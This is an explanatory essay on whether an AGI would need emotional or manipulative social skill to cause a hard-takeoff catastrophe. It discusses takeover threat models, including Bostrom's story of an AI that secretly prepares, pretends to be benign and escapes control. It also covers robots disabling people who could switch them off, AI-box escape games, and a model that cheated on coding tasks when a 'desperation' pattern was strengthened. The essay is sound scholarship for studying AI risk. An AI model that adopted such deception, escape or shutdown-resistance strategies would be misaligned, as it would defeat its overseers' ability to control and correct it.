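# Whether an AGI would need emotional or manipulative social skill to pose a hard-takeoff risk

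## What a hard takeoff is, and which social skills are in question

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, too fast for people to correct course if something goes wrong. Estimates of its length usually range from days to months. It comes up in discussions of AI risk because a system that surpassed its makers so quickly might also gain power over them. People have long disagreed about which skills it would need to do so. One old argument is that it would have to understand and manipulate the people overseeing it, since they control the computers, money and machinery it would lack. On this view, an isolated system without such skill would stay limited, however good its science was.

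Part of this disagreement comes from loose wording. People use "takeoff" for two different events and "social skill" for at least five abilities, and those who say a system would need such skill rarely say when.

### The basic terms

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A system that could do the jobs of both a tax lawyer and a structural engineer would be a candidate, unlike a program that only plays chess. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities worth 10% each, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

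Their list of abilities includes theory of mind (attributing mental states to others) under reasoning, alongside deduction and planning, and recognition of facial expressions under vision. It doesn't include persuasion or manipulation. By this standard, a system that couldn't persuade anyone might still get full marks, though it would fall somewhat short of AGI if it had no grasp of other minds. The scoring doesn't show whether a system could be superb at AI research without understanding people.

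Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved system then makes further improvements. For example, if a model finds a way to halve the cost of training, its developers can spend the savings on a stronger model, which finds the next saving sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that the process feeds back into itself, and draws no philosophical conclusion about selfhood. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if the AI builds an entirely new system or the gains quickly fizzle out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a stricter definition, from 2001 and 2007, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which the change must increase the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on particular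 tasks.

In the early picture of a hard takeoff, one program rewrites its own code and has nobody to persuade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) instead describes AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure producing each round of improvement together. Human decisions then become part of the takeoff, because somebody has to approve the experiments and allocate the computers. But the AI may not need to manipulate anyone, since researchers mostly approve experiments because they want the results.

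In a soft takeoff the rise takes years or decades, so laws and safety research have some chance of keeping up. In a hard takeoff, a laboratory's system might match its staff in March and by April be able to do a decade of their work in an afternoon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used three categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). "Hard takeoff" in the usual sense covers the fast category and the quicker end of the moderate one.

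A takeover is AI systems gaining lasting power over people against their will. An example would be AI systems that ran a country's power grid and that no government could switch off or overrule. A boxed system is an AI system cut off from networks and machinery, so it affects the world only through what its overseers read and do. A computer in a locked room that prints designs for new alloys would be a boxed system. The overseers are the people who decide what the system may access and whether it keeps running, such as the manager who chooses which alloys to make and the technician who can turn the computer off.

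### Where the idea came from

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core idea of a hard takeoff in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, links this idea to what Vernor Vinge (1993) and Ray Kurzweil (2005) called the Singularity. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If tools that improve tools lead to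 an explosion, Engelbart's project was a good place to look for one, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that in every past case an unchanging human brain had made the improvements, whereas an AI redesigning itself would have no such fixed part. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers remain divided even on whether such explosions are possible.

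Part of the disagreement can be put mathematically. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compares self-improvement to a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total returns grow linearly, y = mt. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the current amount, dy/dt = my, and is therefore exponential, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expects a real feedback loop either to peter out or to explode, with a soft takeoff as a narrow "keyhole" between the two. A reader commenting on the post objected that the equation contains no keyhole, since m can take any value and growth can be arbitrarily slow or fast.

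The reader is right about that equation. There is a sharper divide in the more general form dy/dt = m·y^p, where p measures how strongly present ability feeds into further progress. If y starts at 1 and m is 1 per year, a p of one half multiplies ability by 36 over ten years, and a p of 1 multiplies it by about 22,000. If p is 2, ability becomes infinite after exactly one year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for infinite capability in finite time, and points out that Good's conclusion may fail if ideas become harder to find or if some step in the loop becomes a bottleneck. No physical system reaches infinity, and Yudkowsky says he does not mean it literally. The important question is whether growth stays steep long enough for AI to surpass people.

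In Bostrom's version of the model, a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. A takeoff depends on human work until "crossover", Bostrom's term for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the effort.

### A rise in ability and a use of it

In Hanson's 2008 summary of Yudkowsky's position, a single computer goes "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to so smart that it could take over the world. This combines a takeoff, which is a rise in ability, with a takeover, which is one use of that ability. Yudkowsky separated the two in a comment in the same exchange, saying that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise lists AI takeover as one of several challenges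 that an explosion would bring, alongside takeover by the people who controlled the superintelligence.

A large gain in intelligence may not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, criticises Bostrom for assuming that it must. Bostrom likens the relation between a supercomputer and a person to that between a person and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the relation between an elephant and a mouse.

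Takeovers have also happened without a takeoff. In the reading-group thread that KatjaGrace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence 7*, one commenter pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that disease caused much of the collapse and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. In a later comment, Daniel Kokotajlo agreed about the rebels but argued that an AGI would have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AGI advising one of them. In that scenario, the decisive skill would be handling allies, which is a highly social skill.

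A system might need social skill for the takeoff but not the takeover, or the other way round. A research system whose computing budget depends on a committee's goodwill has to keep the committee happy to improve, but might later control enough automated machinery to need no one. A system that can improve itself on its existing hardware needs nobody's goodwill at first, but if it is isolated from the outside world, it will eventually need people to build or connect something for it. Bostrom's takeover story follows the second pattern, with the deception coming after the intelligence explosion. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises it, researchers make an AI that helps improve itself; the AI becomes the main force in its own improvement; it then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping control if it must; and finally it acts openly.

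### Five abilities that go by one name

"Social skill" covers at least these:

- having emotions, such as fear, affection or pride (whether a system would need any in order to have goals at all is a separate dispute);
- recognising emotions in others, from a face, a voice or a paragraph of text;
- social modelling, also called theory of mind, which means predicting what people believe, want, feel and will do;
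- persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by communication, honest or not;
- manipulation, which means influence that works by misleading people or getting round their judgment, and so includes deception.

A person can have some of these social skills without the others. A swindler can feel almost nothing while accurately recognizing a victim's loneliness, predicting what the victim will believe, and lying. A sincere speaker at a funeral can feel the emotions they express and change how listeners feel and act, without misleading anyone and perhaps without giving much thought to what the listeners are thinking.

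A chess engine is at the far end. In the standard design, it searches through its own moves and its opponent's possible replies, assuming the opponent will choose the most damaging one. It models only the moves, and doesn't represent the opponent as tired, hoping for a draw, or mistaken about where the danger is.

A less familiar case is a program that tries thousands of headlines on readers and keeps the ones that get clicks. If the winning headlines mislead, the program manipulates people without modeling anyone's mind.

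| Case | Has emotions | Recognises them | Models people | Persuades | Manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm swindler | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere speaker | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Chess engine | No | No | Moves only | No | No |
| Headline tester | No | No | Clicks only | Yes | If the headlines mislead |

Each of these also comes in degrees. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) grades tasks by how much modelling of other minds they demand. The lowest tasks demand none. Higher tasks require some basic intuition about how others behave, then a full theory of mind, and the highest require working out how the beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions of several agents will interact. Speeding up a training algorithm belongs near the bottom of such a scale, and holding together a wartime coalition belongs at the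 top.

Bostrom tends to group different social abilities together. One of the six "superpowers" in his book *Superintelligence* is social manipulation, which covers escaping human control, winning support and steering people towards desired courses of action. Honest persuasion could achieve the last two. His earlier essay of the same name (Bostrom, 2009) includes "social intuition" in its definition of intelligence and expects a superintelligence to be extremely effective at "persuading and manipulating". Anyone who accepts that definition will find a socially inept superintelligence close to a contradiction, while someone who thinks of intelligence as skill at science and engineering will find it easy to imagine.

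### The necessity claim and its three readings

The necessity claim is that an AGI could not turn a hard takeoff into a catastrophe without skill at manipulating people. A system with no feelings could have that skill. The claim is also stronger than the claim that the system would have to persuade people. Suppose a boxed system truthfully reports a promising drug, and its overseers, rightly impressed, give it a laboratory, which it later misuses. If it had no plan to misuse the laboratory when it made the report, it persuaded them without manipulating them.

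The claim has three readings, which differ over when the system needs the skill. On the early reading, it needs the skill at the start to get the resources for a takeoff. On the late reading, the takeoff can run without any manipulation, but the system needs the skill at some later stage, for instance to get out of a box. On the weak reading, it never needs the skill, though having it would make success faster or more likely. The weak reading contradicts the claim that the skill is necessary, but it belongs with the others because people who say "it would have to manipulate us" sometimes mean only that manipulating us would be the easy way to succeed.

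Whether leaving social skill out of a system would keep people safe depends on which reading is true. If the early reading is true, a system without the skill never takes off, so leaving it out works for as long as it stays out. If the late reading is true, leaving it out works only if the system can't acquire the skill along the way, and *Superintelligence 8* notes Bostrom's suggestion that an AI strong in AI research might build its own social skills. If the weak reading is true, leaving the skill out reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

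A skill is necessary for a catastrophe if no catastrophe can happen without it, and sufficient if having it is enough to cause one. A skilled swindler in solitary confinement, with no visitors or mail, can't swindle anyone, so the skill isn't sufficient. An experiment that finds AI systems to be very persuasive is evidence of how much manipulation could achieve, but it doesn't show whether a system could cause a catastrophe without it. One workable route to catastrophe without manipulation would refute the necessity claim, so defending the claim requires ruling out every such route. A route that goes only part of the way may refute only one reading of the claim. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines a slowly improving AI that suddenly gains a great deal of computing power, perhaps just by renting it, without persuading anyone. If that could happen, the early reading is false, but the late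 reading could still be true, because gaining computing power is not itself a catastrophe.

Suppose two engineers are arguing about a boxed AGI that designs alloys and, between jobs, improves its own software. One says it needs no social skill, since better software comes from understanding software. The other says it does, since however much it improves, it is still in a locked room and someone has to let it out. The first engineer is denying the early reading and the second is asserting the late one, and in Bostrom's four-stage story both are right. They would really disagree if the first also thought the system could get from the locked room to a catastrophe without deceiving anyone, or if the second thought the software improvements themselves depended on manipulating the staff.

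## Whether the system would need emotions of its own

Several prominent scientists disagree with both engineers' assumption that the alloy-designing AGI would leave its locked room if it could. They argue that people crave power because evolution gave them drives and emotions, and that a machine without these would not want to dominate anyone, however clever it became. If the scientists are right, the necessity claim hardly matters, because a system with no interest in power wouldn't seize it even if it could manipulate everyone in the building.

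Someone might accept that a system without emotions could have a reason to escape confinement, but still doubt that it would have the skill to manipulate the feelings of the people who could release it.

### The argument from absent drives

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the argument in 2018 in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from the book *Enlightenment Now*. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun followed in 2019 with Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, and the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins in the 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. Their versions share four premises:

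1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and doesn't supply the goal.
2. People want survival and dominance because natural selection built those wants into their brains.
3. AI systems did not evolve, so they will lack those wants unless someone builds them in.
4. A system that doesn't want survival or dominance for its own sake won't fight for them.

Pinker argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." The two occur together in people, but he argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cheerfully barbecue themselves for humans to eat. LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Orangutans are among the smartest animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear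 hierarchy, while the males fight over mates.

Hawkins argues that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, produces intelligence by building a model of the world, and that this model, like a map, has no goals of its own. He attributes fear and ambition to older parts of the brain, which he says engineers don't need to copy. Machines without fear or ambition "will not care at all if they are shut down", according to a passage quoted in *A new theory of intelligence*.

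People who worry about AI takeover mostly accept that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals. Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he argues that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He also warns against attributing human passions to machines, and expects an AI's motives to be less human-like than those of a space alien, which would at least have evolved.

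The claim weakens Pinker's dismissal of the fear that an AI told to maximise human happiness would put everyone on a dopamine drip. Pinker argues that any system clever enough to do this would understand what people had meant. Perhaps it would, but by Pinker's own distinction, understanding what people meant is not the same as wanting to do it.

The premise about evolution is open to question. AI systems have no primate ancestors, but selection can act on anything that is copied with variations. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) cites the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who warn that "evolvable AI" might become dangerous long before it reached human level. A system would also need some motivation to act on Hawkins's map. Hawkins himself points out that a crew of construction robots on Mars would be useless if it sat idle all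 day, so its builders would have to give it some motivation. The argument then depends on the last premise, that a system which doesn't value survival or power for its own sake won't pursue them.

### Pursuing power as a means

Some evidence suggests that goals depend on emotion, at least in people. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients whose brain damage had dulled their emotions but left their intellect largely intact. They made disastrous decisions, and some could barely decide at all. Human brains seem to use emotion to rank options, but that doesn't mean every system must. A chess engine, for example, chooses moves without emotion by giving each resulting position a number.

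The main reply to the absent-drives argument starts from this kind of bare ranking. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve whatever else it wants. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applied this to a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess without power, so it would rank any action that lets someone unplug it very low. It would also try to get more computing power, because that would improve its chess.

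Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which may have encouraged the idea that they involve feelings. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls some critics objecting that the argument "only applies to emotional systems". Omohundro answered that the same logic covers committees, companies and bacteria. Bostrom dislikes the word "drives" for this reason and offers filing tax returns as a better comparison. Most people file because not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, not because they have an urge to.

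Survival isn't always useful for achieving a goal. Bostrom's argument assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. It would have more reason to keep its goal from changing, since a copy with a different goal wouldn't help achieve the original one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied directly to LeCun and Zador in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. His example is a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off on the way. Leaving the person alone gives an expected score of 0.99, and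 pressing the button gives 1. Pressing the button gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell as saying that this takes "no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct".

The arithmetic is right, but pressing the button is the better choice at every probability only because the robot loses nothing by pressing it. If pressing it reduced the robot's reward by 0.05, the robot would leave the person alone unless the chance of a switch-off rose above 5%. LeCun instead objected in the exchange that the robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee has arrived, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards in it. He may be right, but this undermines the original argument, because if the machine needs safeguards in its objective, its lack of a survival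 instinct wasn't what made it safe.

One such safeguard makes the robot unsure of its own objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses a robot that can disable its off switch. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the user, and only the user knows which. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and shutting itself down is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and leaves the switch working, the user will stop it in the bad case, and the average rises to 5. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working. A robot that was certain of the action's value would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose whenever the user pressed the switch by mistake. Neither robot has feelings, and they behave differently because only the uncertain one has something to learn from the user.

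### How likely such a machine is to seek power

An ordinary chess program doesn't resist being unplugged. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) objects to Omohundro that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves it searches, which doesn't include its power supply. This is a fair point about chess programs, but it is harder to apply to an AGI, because a system that could do most cognitive work would have to represent computers, budgets and the people who control them.

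The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with most of Gallow's aims, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. Likewise, a superintelligence whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and amass resources first.

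To see what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. Gallow draws these desires at random, giving each possible outcome a value independent of the others. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two actions, even if one is seizing a power grid and the other is leaving it alone, because every set of desires that favours seizing the grid is matched by an equally likely set that favours leaving it alone.

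Some biases do appear in more complicated choices. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. Sia's values for these outcomes are independent random draws, so each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three, so it chooses to keep them with probability 2/3. For a similar reason, it favours choices that lead to further choices. If one of ten prizes is on offer each day and taking a prize ends the game, the chance that Sia's favourite comes after the first day is nine in ten, so it will probably wait. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions with more predictable results.

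None of these biases is a bias towards power in the usual sense. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette in which survivors may play again but refusing ends the game. Sia's preference for further choices would make it more likely to pull the trigger. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

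How much this matters for real systems depends on the assumption that goals are drawn at random. Developers choose goals for useful work, such as writing software, running businesses and designing alloys, and computers, money and continued operation help with most of those jobs. A calculation that gives equal weight to goals that need resources and goals hostile to them can't settle what such a system would do. But the point about the drawbacks of escape still holds. A system that designs alloys has much less reason to escape if its task is short and escape is risky than if its task is endless and escape is easy.

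Gallow's result about preserving desires has critics. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has the goal. Someone who gives up the piano, for example, isn't irrational for no longer practising. This counts against the claim that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The argument is less reassuring about a system that chooses plans by their predicted effect on its present goal, because such a system would avoid changing the goal whether or not rationality required it.

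Other philosophers doubt that the general argument can predict much. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but notes that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, holds that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still think the general argument suggests that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

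*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* distinguishes between which plans would work, which depends on the world, and which plans a system picks, which depends on its own decision-making. One system might take the most effective plan it finds, while another rejects the dangerous ones and keeps looking. A system can therefore seek power without having emotions, and it can also have goals without seeking power. The absent-drives argument doesn't guarantee that a system won't seek power, but it is correct that intelligence alone gives no reason to expect a system to try to take over.

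### Using feelings without sharing them

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. A doctor shows cognitive empathy by noticing that a patient is frightened, and affective empathy by feeling some of that fear too. Manipulating someone through their emotions seems to require only cognitive empathy, but cognitive empathy might depend on affective empathy. People may work out what others feel partly by imagining themselves in the same situation and noticing their own reactions. If so, a person who had never felt shame would be poor at guessing what shames others.

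Meffert and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced Spontaneous but Relatively Normal Deliberate Vicarious Representations in Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, and 26 other people. While watching videos of emotional interactions between hands, the offenders showed weaker activity in regions that respond when a person experiences such interactions directly. The gap shrank markedly when the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the videos. The offenders apparently could share feelings but mostly didn't do so unprompted. However, the sample was small, and the scans didn't measure skill at manipulation.

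Wai and Tiliopoulos (2012), in *The Affective and Cognitive Empathic Nature of the Dark Triad of Personality*, tested 139 university students for psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian traits. Students with stronger traits tended to have weaker affective empathy but showed little sign of weaker cognitive empathy. The study relied partly on questionnaires, and people are bad judges of their own cognitive empathy, so it gives only limited support to the popular picture of the cold manipulator who reads people perfectly. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are Self-Report Cognitive Empathy Ratings Valid Proxies for Cognitive Empathy Ability?*, pooled 85 studies with more than 14,000 participants and found that self-ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in test performance.

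Manipulative people look less emotionally skilled on performance tests. *Not Just Fear and Sadness* (Dawel et al., 2012), a meta-analysis, found that people with psychopathy were worse at recognising a wide range of emotions in faces and voices. *Emotional Intelligence, Machiavellianism and Emotional Manipulation* (Austin et al., 2007), a study of 199 people, found that the more Machiavellian participants endorsed emotional manipulation more readily but scored lower on emotional intelligence. They may not have been any better at manipulating people.

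The calm swindler is therefore possible but probably not typical. People who share less of others' feelings seem to read those feelings somewhat less well, but they are far from unable to read them. These studies can't show what happens in a mind with no feelings, because everyone in them had some. They also concern humans, who learn about emotion partly by feeling it, whereas a language model learns about it from an enormous number of written descriptions.

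### Emotion in language models

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, gave five standard emotional intelligence tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. In a typical question, a man's colleague has stolen his idea and is getting the credit, and the test-taker chooses which of several responses would work best. Talking to his manager is a better answer than stealing an idea back. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

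ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of the tests, which the researchers gave to 467 people along with the originals. The two sets were equally difficult on average, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46. Memorisation could more easily explain answering published questions than writing workable new ones.

These tests measure knowledge of what people typically feel and which responses usually help. This knowledge is close to cognitive empathy, although choosing from a list is easier than handling an angry colleague over several weeks. The tests don't measure affective empathy. A model could get every answer right whether or not it felt anything, just as a person can know that bereavement causes grief without grieving.

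Interpretability research studies the internal workings that produce a model's answers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak and colleagues (2025) traced how models infer emotions from descriptions of events and found the relevant processing concentrated in particular parts of the network. They could change which emotion the model inferred by altering its internal representation of a judgement about the event, such as who was responsible for it.

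*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity for each. The same patterns appeared in other situations where the emotion would make sense, and they affected the model's behavior. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it couldn't solve honestly, while strengthening the pattern for calm made it cheat less.

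Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions", meaning that they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people, and leaves open whether the model feels anything. The experiment couldn't have settled that, because it measured activity and behaviour, which could be the same with or without inner experience. The result does weaken the premise that machines will lack anything like human drives unless someone builds them in. Nobody set out to give the model a counterpart of desperation, which came largely from training on human writing and made the model behave worse.

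## The argument that a self-improving system must manipulate people

A system with no feelings may still have reasons to seek more computing power, but it has to get that power from somewhere. The alloy-designing AGI in the locked room runs on a computer that people own and can switch off. The old argument that such a system must manipulate people starts from its dependence on them.

### The four premises

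The argument goes like this:

1. A self-improving system starts with access and resources that people control.
2. To keep improving, or to act on the world, it needs more than it starts with.
3. Only people can supply what it needs.
4. People won't supply it knowingly, so the system must manipulate them.

"Knowingly" here means understanding what the system would do with what it is given. Suppose the alloy system tries to get a network connection so it can move itself out of the technician's reach. The overseers would refuse if they knew its purpose, so it can get the connection only by misleading them or bypassing their judgment. If all four premises are true, so is the necessity claim, because a system that can neither improve nor act can't cause a catastrophe.

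The "or" in the second premise joins two different needs. If the system needs more resources to keep improving, that supports the early reading of the necessity claim, but if it needs them only to act, that supports the late reading.

People draw opposite conclusions from these premises because they add different assumptions. Some conclude that a clever system will realise it has to manipulate its overseers and will learn to, which assumes that a system capable of taking off can acquire whatever skill it lacks. Others conclude that developers should build a system that is brilliant at science but has no grasp of people, because it couldn't take off. They assume that developers can leave a skill out and keep it out, which contradicts the first assumption.

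The alarming conclusion requires only that manipulation would be useful to the system, but the reassuring one requires that the system can't do without it. If a system could earn money online and rent its own computers, it could get what it needs without people's misplaced trust, and the scientist with no grasp of people would no longer be stuck. A system that did understand people would be at least as worrying as before. Doubts about whether people control everything a system needs, or would refuse to hand it over, therefore mainly weaken the reassuring conclusion.

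### Bostrom's superpowers

Chapter 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the best-known account of how an AI might take over. It lists six "cognitive superpowers", and *Superintelligence 8* summarises what each one does.

| Superpower | What it would do for the system |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raise its own intelligence |
| Strategising | Achieve distant goals and overcome opposition |
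| Social manipulation | Escape human control, win support, steer what people do |
| Hacking | Steal hardware, money and infrastructure; escape human control |
| Technology research | Create military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to spend on a takeover |

The list includes escaping human control twice, under social manipulation and under hacking. It also includes stealing resources by hacking and earning them, neither of which requires manipulating anyone. So the list doesn't support the premise that a system would have to act through people. It fits that premise better if the system is boxed, because a computer with no network connection can't break into a bank, and can't sell anything unless its overseers sell it.

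Bostrom also counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Swindlers regularly talk people out of their savings with far less skill at social manipulation than that, and a boxed system might not need a superpower to manipulate one tired technician. The claim that a system would need to manipulate people is therefore much weaker than the claim that it would need Bostrom's superpower of social manipulation, and evidence that AI systems lack the superpower wouldn't show that they lack enough skill to be dangerous.

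Bostrom calls the four phases of his takeover story pre-criticality, recursive self-improvement, covert preparation and overt implementation. The system deceives people only in the third. In the first, it doesn't need to trick the researchers who build it, because they want a better AI. In the second, it may develop whichever superpowers it still lacks, though whether one skill can build the others is a separate dispute. The last phase may begin with the system killing people to remove opposition. The system escapes human control only if it needs to, so the story also allows for a system that nobody confined.

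A seminar handout, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, reduces the book to three premises: a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control, its intelligence wouldn't determine its goals, and it would want resources whatever its goals were. None of these premises involves manipulating people. According to the handout, Bostrom distrusts confinement because a superintelligence would likely see ways to manipulate "the world" that people don't, and "the world" includes physics and software as well as psychology. Bostrom's conclusion could therefore be true even if a self-improving system didn't need to manipulate people.

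Yudkowsky tested the human side of the argument with role-playing games over text chat. He played a boxed AI and persuaded some, but not all, of its guards to let it out. Friedenbach (2015), in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* and the discussion below it, objected that the rules favoured the AI and that the games were "totally divorced from any sane reality" about how AGI might develop and what controls it might face. Friedenbach still took the question of whether confinement works seriously, and wanted real experiments on how far the answer depends on the way an AI is built. The objection is fair, because a few volunteers in a game are poor evidence about a laboratory with procedures and several people watching. Even realistic games couldn't have supported the claim that an AI must manipulate people, because they would have tested only whether talking could be enough for it to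 get out.

### Improving on the same computers

A system doesn't necessarily need more hardware to improve. A better training method produces a stronger model from the same amount of computing, and more efficient software lets the same machines run more copies of an AI researcher. If those copies then find further savings, the process might continue for a long time without outside help. People who study this possibility call it a software-only intelligence explosion.

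A simple model shows what it would take. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a time T, and each later doubling takes a fraction q of the time of the one before. The total time is

T + qT + q²T + … = T/(1 − q), if q is below 1.

If T is 12 months and q is 0.7, the doublings take 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and all of them together take 40 months. If q is 1, every doubling takes a year. If q is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table keeps T at 12 months and varies q.

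| q | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 | 78 months | 120 months |
| 1 | 120 months | No limit |
| 1.2 | 26 years | No limit |

A takeoff that lasts forty months can still be hard, because most of that time goes on the early doublings. When q is 0.7, the first five doublings take 33 months and the next five take less than six. The overseers would see a 32-fold gain over nearly three years, then another 32-fold gain in about half a year.

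The infinite end point shouldn't be taken literally here either, since q would presumably rise as the system ran out of easy savings. A takeoff only requires q to stay below 1 until the system has far surpassed people.

The value of q depends on two opposing effects. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the AI researchers more productive, but the next doubling is usually harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, compares the two effects using r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. If r is 2, doubling the total research ever done doubles efficiency twice.

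The value of r determines q. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but by then the AI workforce can do twice as much research per month, so q = 2^(1/r)/2. An r of 2 gives a q of about 0.71, close to the 40-month case. An r of 1 gives a q of 1, and an r of one half gives a q of 2, so that every doubling takes twice as long as the one before. An illustrative chart by Davidson also has its dividing line at an r of 1. Software improvement rises steeply within five to eight months of AI taking over the research if r is above 1, and peters out if r is below 1.

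### Measuring past progress

Nobody knows what r would be for a system that did all its own research. The obvious way to estimate it is to divide the rate at which software has been improving by the rate at which research effort has been growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. If a self-improving system started at that rate and q were 0.7, the whole process would take about 15 months instead of 40.

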